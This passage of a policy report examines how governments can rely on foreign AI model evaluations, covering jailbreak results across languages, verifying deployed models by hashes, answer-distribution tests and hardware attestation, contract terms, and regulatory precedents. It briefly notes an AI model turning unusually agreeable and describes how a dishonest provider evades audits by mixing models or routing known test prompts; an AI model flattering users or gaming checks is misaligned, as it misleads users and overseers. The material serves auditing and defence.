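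A successful jailbreak also works on any service with the same model and safeguards until the developer fixes the weakness. The 94 percent figure for R1-0528 was enough reason for any government to add protections before using that model. The 8 percent figure for the American models was much less conclusive, because another jailbreak, or the same one in Korean, might have worked better.

Comparisons between models also hold fairly well across languages. In the agent tests, the larger model did better than the smaller one in all nine languages, although the gap was widest in English and narrower in French and Mandarin. A ministry with no local test could reasonably use a foreign ranking to choose between two models whose scores are far apart. It could not use the ranking to predict how often the better model would fail, and the order of two models with close scores might reverse in another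 language.

Methods may be the easiest part of an evaluation to reuse in another country. Singapore's institute put the multilingual prompts and scoring rules on Moonshot, its free testing software, so a ministry can run them on its own system, change the names and laws, and add the languages it needs. Methods for testing the most dangerous abilities are harder to get. The Canadian institute argues for the greatest possible transparency, but would still withhold insights into jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyber-attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Other governments can therefore adapt the tests of everyday safety, but for the gravest dangers they will often have a foreign conclusion without the means to repeat the tests behind it.

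## Checking that the system in use is the one that was evaluated

A ministry can rely on a foreign evaluation only if it knows that its own system runs the model the evaluators tested. This is easy to check for ordinary software, because security warnings list the affected versions and an auditor can record a code computed from the exact file. AI services usually identify a model only by name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a developer can change the weights, system prompt, filters or serving software without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update and withdrew the update within four days. The model kept its name, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings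 still applied.

The available checks depend on where the weights are. A state that holds them can identify the file exactly. A state that reaches the model over the internet sees only its answers and has to compare them with the evaluated model's answers. If a foreign company runs the model in a local data centre, the state cannot read the weights either, but the machines may be able to produce signed evidence of what they are running.

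### When the state holds the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If US CAISI published the hashes of the GLM-5.2 files it tested, an agency in Delhi could download the model, compute the hashes and check whether it had the same files. Even a model as large as Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would take only about 47 minutes to hash at a gigabyte per second.

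Other files matter besides the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which a program checks the hashes of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) before it lets the model load. A ministry could check its system prompt and filter settings in the same way.

A hash identifies a file but does not describe how the model behaves. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 that US CAISI ran has a different hash from the 16-bit original, although the two got matching scores on the tests US CAISI repeated. A ministry that fine-tunes the model or compresses it to 4 bits also gets a new hash, which does not show whether the change was trivial or removed the model's refusals. The ministry can record the original hash, the program and settings it used, and the new hash so that others can repeat the conversion, but it still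 has to test the resulting model.

Conversely, the same model file can behave differently in two systems. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two small open-weight models on their own machines and compared the output with that of commercial services offering the same models. They set every system to always pick the most probable token, which should have removed the randomness. Across 100 prompts, the services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' machines. The researchers think the likely causes are differences in serving software and GPU calculations that do not repeat exactly. Larger differences come from the system prompt, the connected tools and the other local conditions that keep a foreign result from transferring.

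### When the model is reached over the internet

The simplest check, asking the model what it is, does not work well. Cai and colleagues found that models name only their family and developer, not their size or degree of compression, and that one line in the system prompt can make them claim to be something else.

Comparing answers is more reliable. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two answers to the same question can differ even if nothing has changed. The ministry therefore needs two collections of answers, one from a reference that it trusts and one from the service, and a measure of how far apart they are. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

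$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are two answers drawn independently from the reference, y and y′ are two from the service, and k is a score for how similar two answers are. E means the average over many draws. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers are on average as similar between the sets as within them, so the result is zero.

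Suppose the ministry submits one difficult benefit application many times and asks for a recommendation each time. The score k is 1 if two recommendations match and 0 otherwise.

| Recommendation | Reference | Service today |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60% | 50% |
| Refer to a clerk | 30% | 30% |
| Reject | 10% | 20% |

Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A reference answer matches one from the service with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.41. MMD² is therefore 0.46 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.02.

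Even if the model is unchanged, MMD² between two real samples is almost never exactly zero, so the ministry needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. It can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new collections, compute MMD² again and repeat this a thousand times. If it had 100 answers on each side in the proportions above, almost one shuffle in five would give a gap of 0.02 or more, so the ministry could not conclude that anything had changed. With 400 answers on each side, only about two shuffles in a thousand would give a gap that large.

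*AgentProv* (2026) uses the same match-or-no-match score for the tools an agent chooses. This would suit a ministry whose agent decides whether to fetch a record or consult a clerk. Long answers almost never match exactly, so they need a finer score.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared long answers by counting the positions at which two texts agree. In the summer of 2024 they tested companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. They could produce the reference answers themselves because Meta had published the weights. Of the 31 endpoints (one model at one company) they tested at nine companies, 11 differed from Meta's weights. The answers from one endpoint, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B, were about as far from the original's as those of an entirely different model. Each test cost less than a dollar.

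Those figures are two years old, and the companies may have changed their services since then. Liang had also co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that no company saw the results before publication. A flagged endpoint was not always worse, because the size of the difference was only moderately related to the models' scores on a coding test. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test used to flag endpoints typically caught a changed model 77 percent of the time, but it rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

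Cai and colleagues then examined how a dishonest provider could escape detection. When a provider answered a fifth of the requests with a compressed model and the rest with the genuine one, the MMD test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. This is because MMD² is multiplied by m² when only a share m of the answers comes from the changed model. In the ministry's example, using the changed model for 20 percent of requests would reduce MMD² from 0.02 to 0.0008. The ministry would then need 25 times as many answers, or 10,000 on each side, to be equally sure. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

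Newer methods handle some of these problems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to be harder to evade. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a reference copy, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the others. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, this requires access to the reference model's internal probabilities. A ministry could use the test to check a cloud company that serves Kimi K3, but not to check GPT-6 Astra.

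*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the service's answers. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change to the model changes which one it outputs. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of its kind. It shows that something has changed since the last measurement, but not what changed or whether the model became less safe.

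The main difficulty with a closed model is choosing a reference. The ministry cannot run its own copy, so it can only compare the service with earlier answers. If it starts saving answers on the day the service opens, it can notice later changes, but it will not know whether the model matched the evaluators' version on that day. An evaluator such as UK AISI could record answers to harmless prompts during its tests and share them with other governments. It would have to use the customer's settings, because the versions it tests with safeguards off might answer differently. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping others secret and changing them over time. If the secret prompts showed a change that the public ones did not, the provider might have adjusted its model to pass the public check.

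Buyers who use resellers have the most reason to run such tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow" services that claim to offer official models without regional restrictions, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. It examined three of the services in detail and found signs that some endpoints served a different model from the one advertised. Export restrictions like those of June 2026 could push foreign users towards these services.

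### When a foreign company runs the model in a local data centre

The ministry of social affairs from the first section has an encrypted copy of the model in its own capital. A hash of the encrypted file would show only whether somebody had replaced the file. The ministry would need hardware attestation to learn which model is running.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The company that runs the machine should not be able to read or alter what happens inside. Intel and AMD build such environments into server processors, and NVIDIA has added the feature to its recent GPUs. Attestation has three steps:

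1. The chip measures the software by computing a hash of what it loads at the start.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that should never leave the hardware. The ministry can send a random number beforehand for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The ministry checks the signature against the chip maker's public records and compares the measurement with a list of values it has approved.

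The measured software can contain the hash of the approved weights and load only weights that match it. The ministry would then know which weights were running without seeing them. The developer would give away no secrets, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tie an evaluation result to a running model. The evaluator loads its encrypted test questions and code into a trusted execution environment, and the developer loads the encrypted weights. Neither can see what the other supplied. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement that contains the hash of the model, the hash of the tests and the result. It publishes the statement in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second environment looks up the statement, checks that the weights have the same hash and stops if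 they do not. Each answer can come with a signature that links it to the model and its test result.

With this design, a ministry could verify that the model answering its questions is the one scored in a foreign report. But the evaluators would have to run their tests inside such an environment, because an evaluator who only sends queries to the developer's servers cannot compute the hash. The prototype used 500 questions from each of three standard benchmarks and reported a score for each benchmark. UK AISI's long simulated network attacks would be much harder to run in a sealed environment. The signature also does not improve the tests themselves.

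### The cost of attestation

The prototype was slow because it ran a small model on ordinary processors. It produced about 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without protection, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from not using GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues thought a version on GPUs with built-in protection could cut the cost to about five times the normal level, and later measurements on such GPUs are much better than that.

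| Source | Test | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | A small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU | 3% less output with 64 users at once, 15% with one |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | NVIDIA H100 GPUs | 4–8% less output |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Attesting common operations such as fine-tuning and chat | Under 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | A 229-billion-parameter model on four to eight newer NVIDIA B200 GPUs | About 1.5–3% less output |

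*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the performance loss shrinks as the GPU handles more requests and longer texts. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also found that badly configured software can lose 30 to 40 percent of performance. They work for a company that sells this kind of protection, and they did not measure the time that attestation takes. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, developed a way to attest what someone has done to a model, such as fine-tuning or compression. A ministry that fine-tuned GLM-5.2 could use it to prove which original model and data it started from.

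*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run large models entirely inside trusted environments, because of memory limits and lost speed. The B200 results are good evidence against this for a model that fits on one server. But Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory (183 gigabytes each), so Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter would need two servers. The overhead of attesting the largest models is therefore still uncertain.

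### Whom the ministry still has to trust

With attestation, the ministry no longer has to trust the developer about which model is running, but it has to trust the chip maker instead. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, as is Amazon, whose hardware Schnabl and colleagues used. A dependent state that doubts an American developer would be relying on American companies to certify which model that developer is running. If the US government ordered a chip maker to certify a false key, a foreign ministry could not tell from the attestation report. A more ordinary worry is that the chip maker could stop providing the certificates and reference values the ministry needs for the check.

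Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which maker's signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one maker's product could expose the weights and the test questions. The alternative products they name are also American, so a second signature would help little against pressure from the US government.

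The ministry also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that a person with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment can forge attestation, even on a fully updated Intel system. They could make an unprotected program appear to have passed NVIDIA's check. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic. Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. The ministry should therefore check which chips the service uses and reject those with a known break.

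A local data centre lets the ministry take precautions that it could not take with one in Virginia. It could ask the domestic telecoms company that owns the building to record who enters the server room, seal the machines and keep a list of the chips inside. The ministry could then accept reports only from the chips on that list. Chuang and colleagues note that some services have begun to verify the location of their machines and to approve individual processors in this way. The American cloud company's technicians would still need to enter sometimes, so the ministry would want somebody to watch them.

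These checks would give the host state evidence about the foreign model, whereas the chip-security controls in the Gulf give American officials evidence about the foreign users.

Few buyers can get attestation for a leading closed model today. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI service does not offer it for Gemini, although Google sells protected machines, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attested AI for public bodies that assess grant applications, which is close to what the benefits ministry does. Its account is more optimistic, citing a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, and a technical approach that Anthropic has published. The two accounts could both be correct if Anthropic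 has described a design but does not sell it. For now, a ministry could build such a service around an open-weight model, but for a closed model it would need a special agreement with the developer.

### Contract terms that can stand in for technical proof

Without attestation, the ministry depends on the supplier's promises. A contract can make those promises specific enough to enforce and to check against what the ministry observes.

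The contract should name the exact version. Some developers sell dated versions, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, and researchers usually treat these as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this with a code that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the setup that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt 69,600 times to six model names, four of them dated. The code changed for every name, from 37 codes in two months for the most stable, a dated version, to 223 for the least stable, the undated GPT-4.1. The codes also depend on hardware and serving software, so the weights may never have changed. Either way, a ministry cannot use the code to check whether it is using the evaluated system, and OpenAI has marked the code for retirement.

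The contract should therefore list, in addition to a date, what the supplier must keep fixed: the weights, their precision, the supplier's own system prompt and the filters. For a closed model, the developer could add the hash of the weights. The ministry could not check the hash itself, but if the developer gave UK AISI and the ministry different hashes, there would be a written record of the difference.

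If the supplier had to announce every change to its servers, the ministry might get hundreds of notices and stop reading them. A workable notice clause might require advance notice of changes to the fixed items and a log of all other changes. It would also need an exception for urgent repairs, so that a developer would not have to wait 30 days before closing a dangerous gap in its safeguards. The supplier could make these repairs first and give notice within a day or two.

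According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". A ministry abroad could read the public disclosures, but it would have no say in what counts as substantial, and even a small change to a filter could matter a great deal to its own service.

A right to retest lets the ministry act on the notice. The ministry would get the new version before its clerks start using it, run its own test cases on both versions, and keep the old one in service until testing is finished. If the new version does worse, the ministry could refuse it, or leave the contract without penalty if the developer will not keep the old version running. The right is of little use unless the tests are ready beforehand, because a ministry that has to write them after the notice arrives will probably use up the notice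 period.

All of these terms depend on the supplier's honesty, which the ministry can partly check by comparing answers. If it measures a large shift in a month when the supplier sent no notice, it has evidence to put to the supplier, though not proof of a breach, because a permitted change in the serving software might also shift the answers.

### What the ministry could obtain today

The table lists what the example ministry could obtain for its closed American model.

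| Check | What it would show | Availability today |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether the file is the one tested | Available for open-weight models; for this model, only as a statement by the developer |
| Saved answers, compared regularly | Whether the service has changed since it opened | Available with an ordinary account |
| Attestation | Which software and weights are running | Suitable hardware is on sale, but the developer would have to agree |
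| Dated version | Which version the supplier claims to serve | Available for some models |
| Notice of changes | What the supplier admits to having changed | Negotiable, more easily for a large customer |
| Right to retest | Whether a new version works for the ministry's own cases | The ministry can run its tests without permission, but only the supplier can keep the old version running |

Even if the ministry got everything in the table, it would still need a hash or reference answers from the evaluators to connect the running model to the UK AISI report it holds. UK AISI's posts on Claude Mythos Preview distinguish an earlier and a later checkpoint, but a buyer cannot match that description to a model file. The ministry could ask UK AISI or the developer to confirm in writing which checkpoint the report covers, which would take either of them little effort.

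If the ministry had chosen an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, it could have used hashes, run the comparison against its own copy and set up attestation on its own servers, all without asking anyone. With the closed model, it should start by saving reference answers before the service opens, because it can't collect them from a version the developer has already replaced.

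## Accepting another state's evaluation

Suppose the ministry of social affairs has every check it could reasonably ask for: a UK AISI report, a hash that ties the report to the model on its servers, and a contract that gives it notice of updates. Its officials still have to decide how much weight to give the report in a decision that their own minister must defend. Regulators of medicines, security products and aircraft have used foreign assessments for decades, and their experience helps answer that question.

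### Four ways to use a foreign result

The World Health Organization (WHO) has carefully defined reliance on another regulator's assessment, because many countries cannot afford to assess every new medicine themselves. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) supports reliance as a general principle. A relying regulator gives "significant weight" to an assessment by another regulator or trusted institution when it reaches its own decision. According to WHO (2020), it remains responsible and accountable for that decision.

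WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines*, a safety manual, describes a range from independent decisions, with no reliance on other regulators, to mutual recognition, with full reliance. Recognition is a formal arrangement under which a regulator accepts another's decision as its own. Before agreeing to it, a regulator should have evidence that the other's requirements are strict enough to meet its own.

The table applies these ideas to AI.

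| Form | What the accepting state must know | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a published report | Which system the evaluators tested, and under what conditions | Nothing in law, but it has no right to ask for what the report omits |
| Reliance | The full assessment, the evaluators' competence, and how its own system and users differ | The chance to find the evaluators' mistakes by repeating the tests |
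| Joint testing | The methods, well enough to carry out a share of them | Sole control over the questions, the timetable and publication |
| Recognition | That the other authority's rules and work are good enough for every case the agreement covers | The decision itself |

Most governments can read only the published reports on frontier models. If the benefits ministry wanted to rely on UK AISI's work in WHO's sense, it would need the unpublished parts, such as transcripts and prompts, and an official who could judge them. *Reliance into Action* stresses that reliance does not mean outsourcing the authority to decide. A ministry that approves whatever UK AISI has tested, because none of its staff can read the report critically, has in practice outsourced the decision.

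In a scale that Wong (2025) adapted from the WHO for a workshop in Vietnam, work-sharing, such as joint testing, ranks below using another regulator's finished assessment, because each authority still does part of the work. As an agreement between states, however, joint testing is more demanding, because the partners have to share methods and sometimes secrets, and each depends on the other to finish its part. The scale also includes regional mechanisms, in which one body evaluates a product for a group of countries. This could suit the Gulf states or a group of African countries, which could share the cost of one team of evaluators.

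Recognition is hard to apply to AI because evaluations usually do not produce a decision that another state could recognise. A medicines regulator approves or refuses a drug, whereas UK AISI reports what a model can do without certifying it as safe, and the developer decides whether to release it. If India agreed to recognise British evaluations, its officials would get test scores and would still have to decide whether they were acceptable.

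### Medicines

Medicines regulators routinely rely on foreign approvals. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products in Latin American and Caribbean* found that 13 of 20 regulators either accept an earlier foreign approval directly or shorten their own review because of it. They rely most on the European Medicines Agency, the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada. Canada, whose medicine approvals other countries use, depends mostly on tests done abroad for frontier AI.

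The same study sets three conditions for reliance to be good practice:

- The trusted regulator's decisions rest on the best evidence, critically appraised.
- The relying regulator adapts the decision to local conditions.
- It has a strong team of its own that can respond when new evidence contradicts the original assessment.

According to the study, regulators may approve products of unknown benefit if these conditions are not met. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet for AI. When UK AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than the one it had tested in April, a government relying on the April result needed someone who would notice the new finding and know what to change.

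WHO also advises national regulators to use the effort that reliance saves for work that nobody else can do for them, such as monitoring side effects, inspecting the market and overseeing local manufacturing and distribution. An Indian or Emirati institute that followed this advice would leave simulated attacks on corporate networks to London and spend its time testing in Telugu or Arabic, checking the cloud company's settings and counting wrongly rejected applications.

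The comparison has limits, partly because medicines regulators have much more power. A company must apply to sell a drug, and the regulator can demand data before allowing any sales. Few states can demand anything from an AI developer before release. Medicines regulators also broadly agree on what a good clinical trial looks like, but there is no equivalent agreement for AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions and counted 16 kinds of mechanism for testing AI or checking claims about it, from red-teaming to certification. Most of the provisions they studied name a mechanism without giving a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure, so two institutes could both report that a model had passed safety testing after running quite different tests.

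In its guidance, WHO also asks a relying regulator to confirm that the local medicine is the same as the one the foreign regulator assessed, including its composition, strength and manufacturing process. A medicine can stay the same for years, whereas Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 after nine weeks, and Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after another twelve. A relying authority that took three months to study each foreign assessment would always have been at least one model behind.

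### Common Criteria and the ceiling on recognition

The closest existing scheme to mutual recognition of software tests is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product and a national body issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, some members issue certificates that all members agree to accept, while others only accept them (Common Criteria India's *International Partners*). The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, after Bangladesh and Cyprus joined as members that only accept certificates (Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*).

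Certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which records how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At level 1, the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions from the outside, while a level 7 examination includes a mathematical check of the design. The level does not measure how secure the product is, so a simple product with a level 2 certificate may be harder to break into than a complicated one at level 4.

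Under the original arrangement of 2000, members accepted certificates up to level 4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, sets out the narrower rule in force since September 2014. Members now recognise ordinary certificates only up to level 2, plus an add-on for fixing flaws. They recognise anything beyond that only if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements that experts from several countries have written for one type of product.

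According to the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*, recognition should go only as far as the common level that the shared profiles can achieve, because the profiles are meant to make results comparable and reproducible. So after 14 years of experience, the members decided they had been accepting too much on trust. A smaller group of European states went on recognising higher levels among themselves. States with closer ties can evidently accept more from one another, and a government may still want its own laboratory for the deepest evaluations.

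An AI arrangement could set a similar ceiling on which evaluations states recognise. States might recognise the results of automated tests on an open-weight model if the evaluators published the model's hash, the questions and the settings, because any other institute could then repeat the tests. They might not recognise expert red-teaming that depends on secret information about weapons. But such a ceiling would leave out the dangers for which dependent states most need foreign help.

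Even the lower part would be hard to set up now, because AI has nothing comparable to the protection profiles. Nobody has written an agreed list of what a model that handles benefit applications must resist, with a test for each item. A Common Criteria certificate also applies only to one version in one configuration. If the manufacturer makes a minor change, it can ask the certifier to confirm that the certificate still holds, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Evaluations often take many months, which is tolerable for a smart card but too slow for a model that the developer will replace within a few months.

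### The Boeing 737 MAX

Relying on another state's evaluation can fail even when the states have agreed on standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under their agreements with the United States, other regulators examined selected features and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

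In both crashes, a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. During flight tests, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from the 0.6 degrees assumed in an early safety analysis to 2.5 degrees. Some people at the FAA who needed to know about the change did not learn of it. The agency had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with American prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed.

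Foreign regulators had therefore relied on an agency that relied heavily on the manufacturer, so their seemingly separate approvals rested largely on one judgement. If each regulator has a 20 percent chance of missing a fault, three working independently would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If two of them simply accept the third's findings, the chance that all three miss it is still 20 percent.

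After the second crash, regulators abroad stopped waiting for the FAA.

| Regulator | Grounded the aircraft | Let it fly again | What it wanted for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | Its own test flights, a procedure for silencing a false stall warning, and additional pilot training |
| India | 12 March 2019 | August 2021 | Training in a MAX simulator, and time to watch the repaired aircraft's record with foreign airlines |
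| United Arab Emirates | 12 March 2019 | February 2021 | Its own assessment instead of following the FAA's decision |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 | |

India also kept checking afterwards. In 2022 its regulator found problems, which no foreign regulator would have discovered, with a simulator used by pilots at the airline SpiceJet. It barred 90 pilots who had used the simulator from flying the MAX until they had repeated their training.

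Canada, India and the UAE kept relying on the FAA's evaluation of most of the design of Boeing's aircraft, but took back responsibility for evaluating the parts where the FAA's judgement had failed. The FAA also opened its certification of the aircraft's flight controls to review by nine foreign regulators, including Canada's and the UAE's. The review concluded in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. AI evaluators who test a model without its tools, filters and system prompt leave the same kind of gap.

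The parallel is weaker in other respects. A crash is impossible to miss, and investigators can recover the flight recorders, while a wrongly rejected benefit application may look like any other rejection. Aviation regulators could order the aircraft grounded in their own airspace. The benefits ministry can switch off its own service, but most governments have no comparable power over a model that their citizens reach through a foreign website. Aviation law also requires manufacturers to get approval for significant design changes. Boeing's dealings with the FAA fell short of what that system needed, but AI developers mostly have no such rule.

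### The network of institutes and the Canada–UK partnership

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they removed the word "safety" from the network's name. Schwab and colleagues report that Canada's institute has since taken a similar name, though the government was still using its old name in October 2026.

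Cooperation in the network is voluntary, so members do not have to share unpublished results or accept each other's findings. Each government can also ignore the results of joint tests, such as the exercises that exposed weak safeguards in several languages. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software. This lets one institute rerun another's test without rebuilding it, provided that it has access to the same model.

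In October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists three priorities:

- They will work on security standards that are compatible enough "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices.
- They will share more information, with sensitive reports going through Five Eyes channels.
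- Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

In the statement, "recognition" refers to security practices, such as how a company protects a model, and neither country commits to accepting the other's test results. The staff exchanges may be more useful in the short run. A Canadian who has spent six months in London would know how UK AISI words its prompts and decides that a test has failed, and could explain this to a department in Ottawa. The statement does not mention access to models. If an American developer forbids UK AISI from sharing its findings, the partnership gives Canada no other way to obtain them.

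### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act allows limited recognition of foreign assessment bodies. Some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, need a check by an independent assessment body before sale. Under Article 39, a body from outside the EU can do these checks if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the requirements for European bodies or an equivalent standard. If India had such an agreement, a qualifying Indian laboratory could test an Indian product for the European market.

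This rule applies to systems sold for particular uses and does not cover the evaluation of general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. It lets foreign test results count in Europe but does not give India or Canada any right to European results.

The Commission has its own powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. It can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code, appoint outside experts and fine developers that refuse.

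On paper, these powers, which UK AISI lacks, could let the EU evaluate a model without its developer volunteering. But a developer can keep a model off the European market, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the US government can forbid the company to provide it. Because the AI Office is short of staff and money, developers may also end up leading how the rules are applied, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite.

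The EU's neighbours and partners could still benefit under a proposal that Schwab and colleagues describe. These countries would record serious incidents in the categories that the EU's code of practice uses and send them to the AI Office, which can then question the developer. Kenya, for example, could trigger an inquiry that it has no power to conduct. But it would depend on European officials to take up the case, and the better-resourced partner would tend to set the agenda and the methods.

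### A technology stability board

In September 2026 Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested creating an international AI safety body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the "technology stability board" would evaluate models before their release to check that they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

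The board did not exist by early December. On 3 December Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". When asked whether governments had agreed to create it, he did not answer directly, saying, "We're working with our allies", Global News reports.

The Financial Stability Board is not well suited as a model for an AI testing body. It has no legal power over banks and coordinates the national authorities that examine them. A board with the same design could compare methods and publish recommendations, but to test unreleased American models it would need the developers' consent and probably the US government's. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board and heads the Bank of England, has called for more international testing and wider access to frontier models, according to Lebanon24's *مثل تربية الأطفال... رئيس بنك إنكلترا يدعو إلى وضع حدود للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

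Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries also want common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessment before release, independent evaluation and an international agency for frontier AI (IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November. One of his four principles is independent assessment of developers' risk management (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026).

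UK AISI also planned to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could matter more for recognition than a new board would, because Common Criteria members accept each other's certificates on the basis of shared requirements. But the standards would be limited by the science behind them. In a letter that Burnham cited on 30 November, UK AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

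The United States is unlikely to help build a strong international body. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and that the American evaluation centre receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's funding. A state that relies on American evaluations therefore depends on a fairly small team and on a government with its own interests.

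### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping covers the European Union and 19 countries or territories without a frontier developer, including Britain, Canada, India and the UAE. The researchers found 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting for general-purpose AI in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills adopted or published by 30 July. Only 85 of these provisions (22 percent) are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of the 85 and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

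Evaluation has even less legal force behind it. The paper counts 136 provisions on testing and verification, of which six are binding. Four of those six require an evaluation, and two of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act, apply to the company that built the model. According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty of this kind, which does not match its detailed findings on Korea. Even if Korea counts, only two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty.

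Of the 136 provisions, 90 let the party under test do the testing itself and 30 allow an independent third party to do it. Some allow either. A foreign state told that a model "has been evaluated under national rules" should therefore ask who evaluated it.

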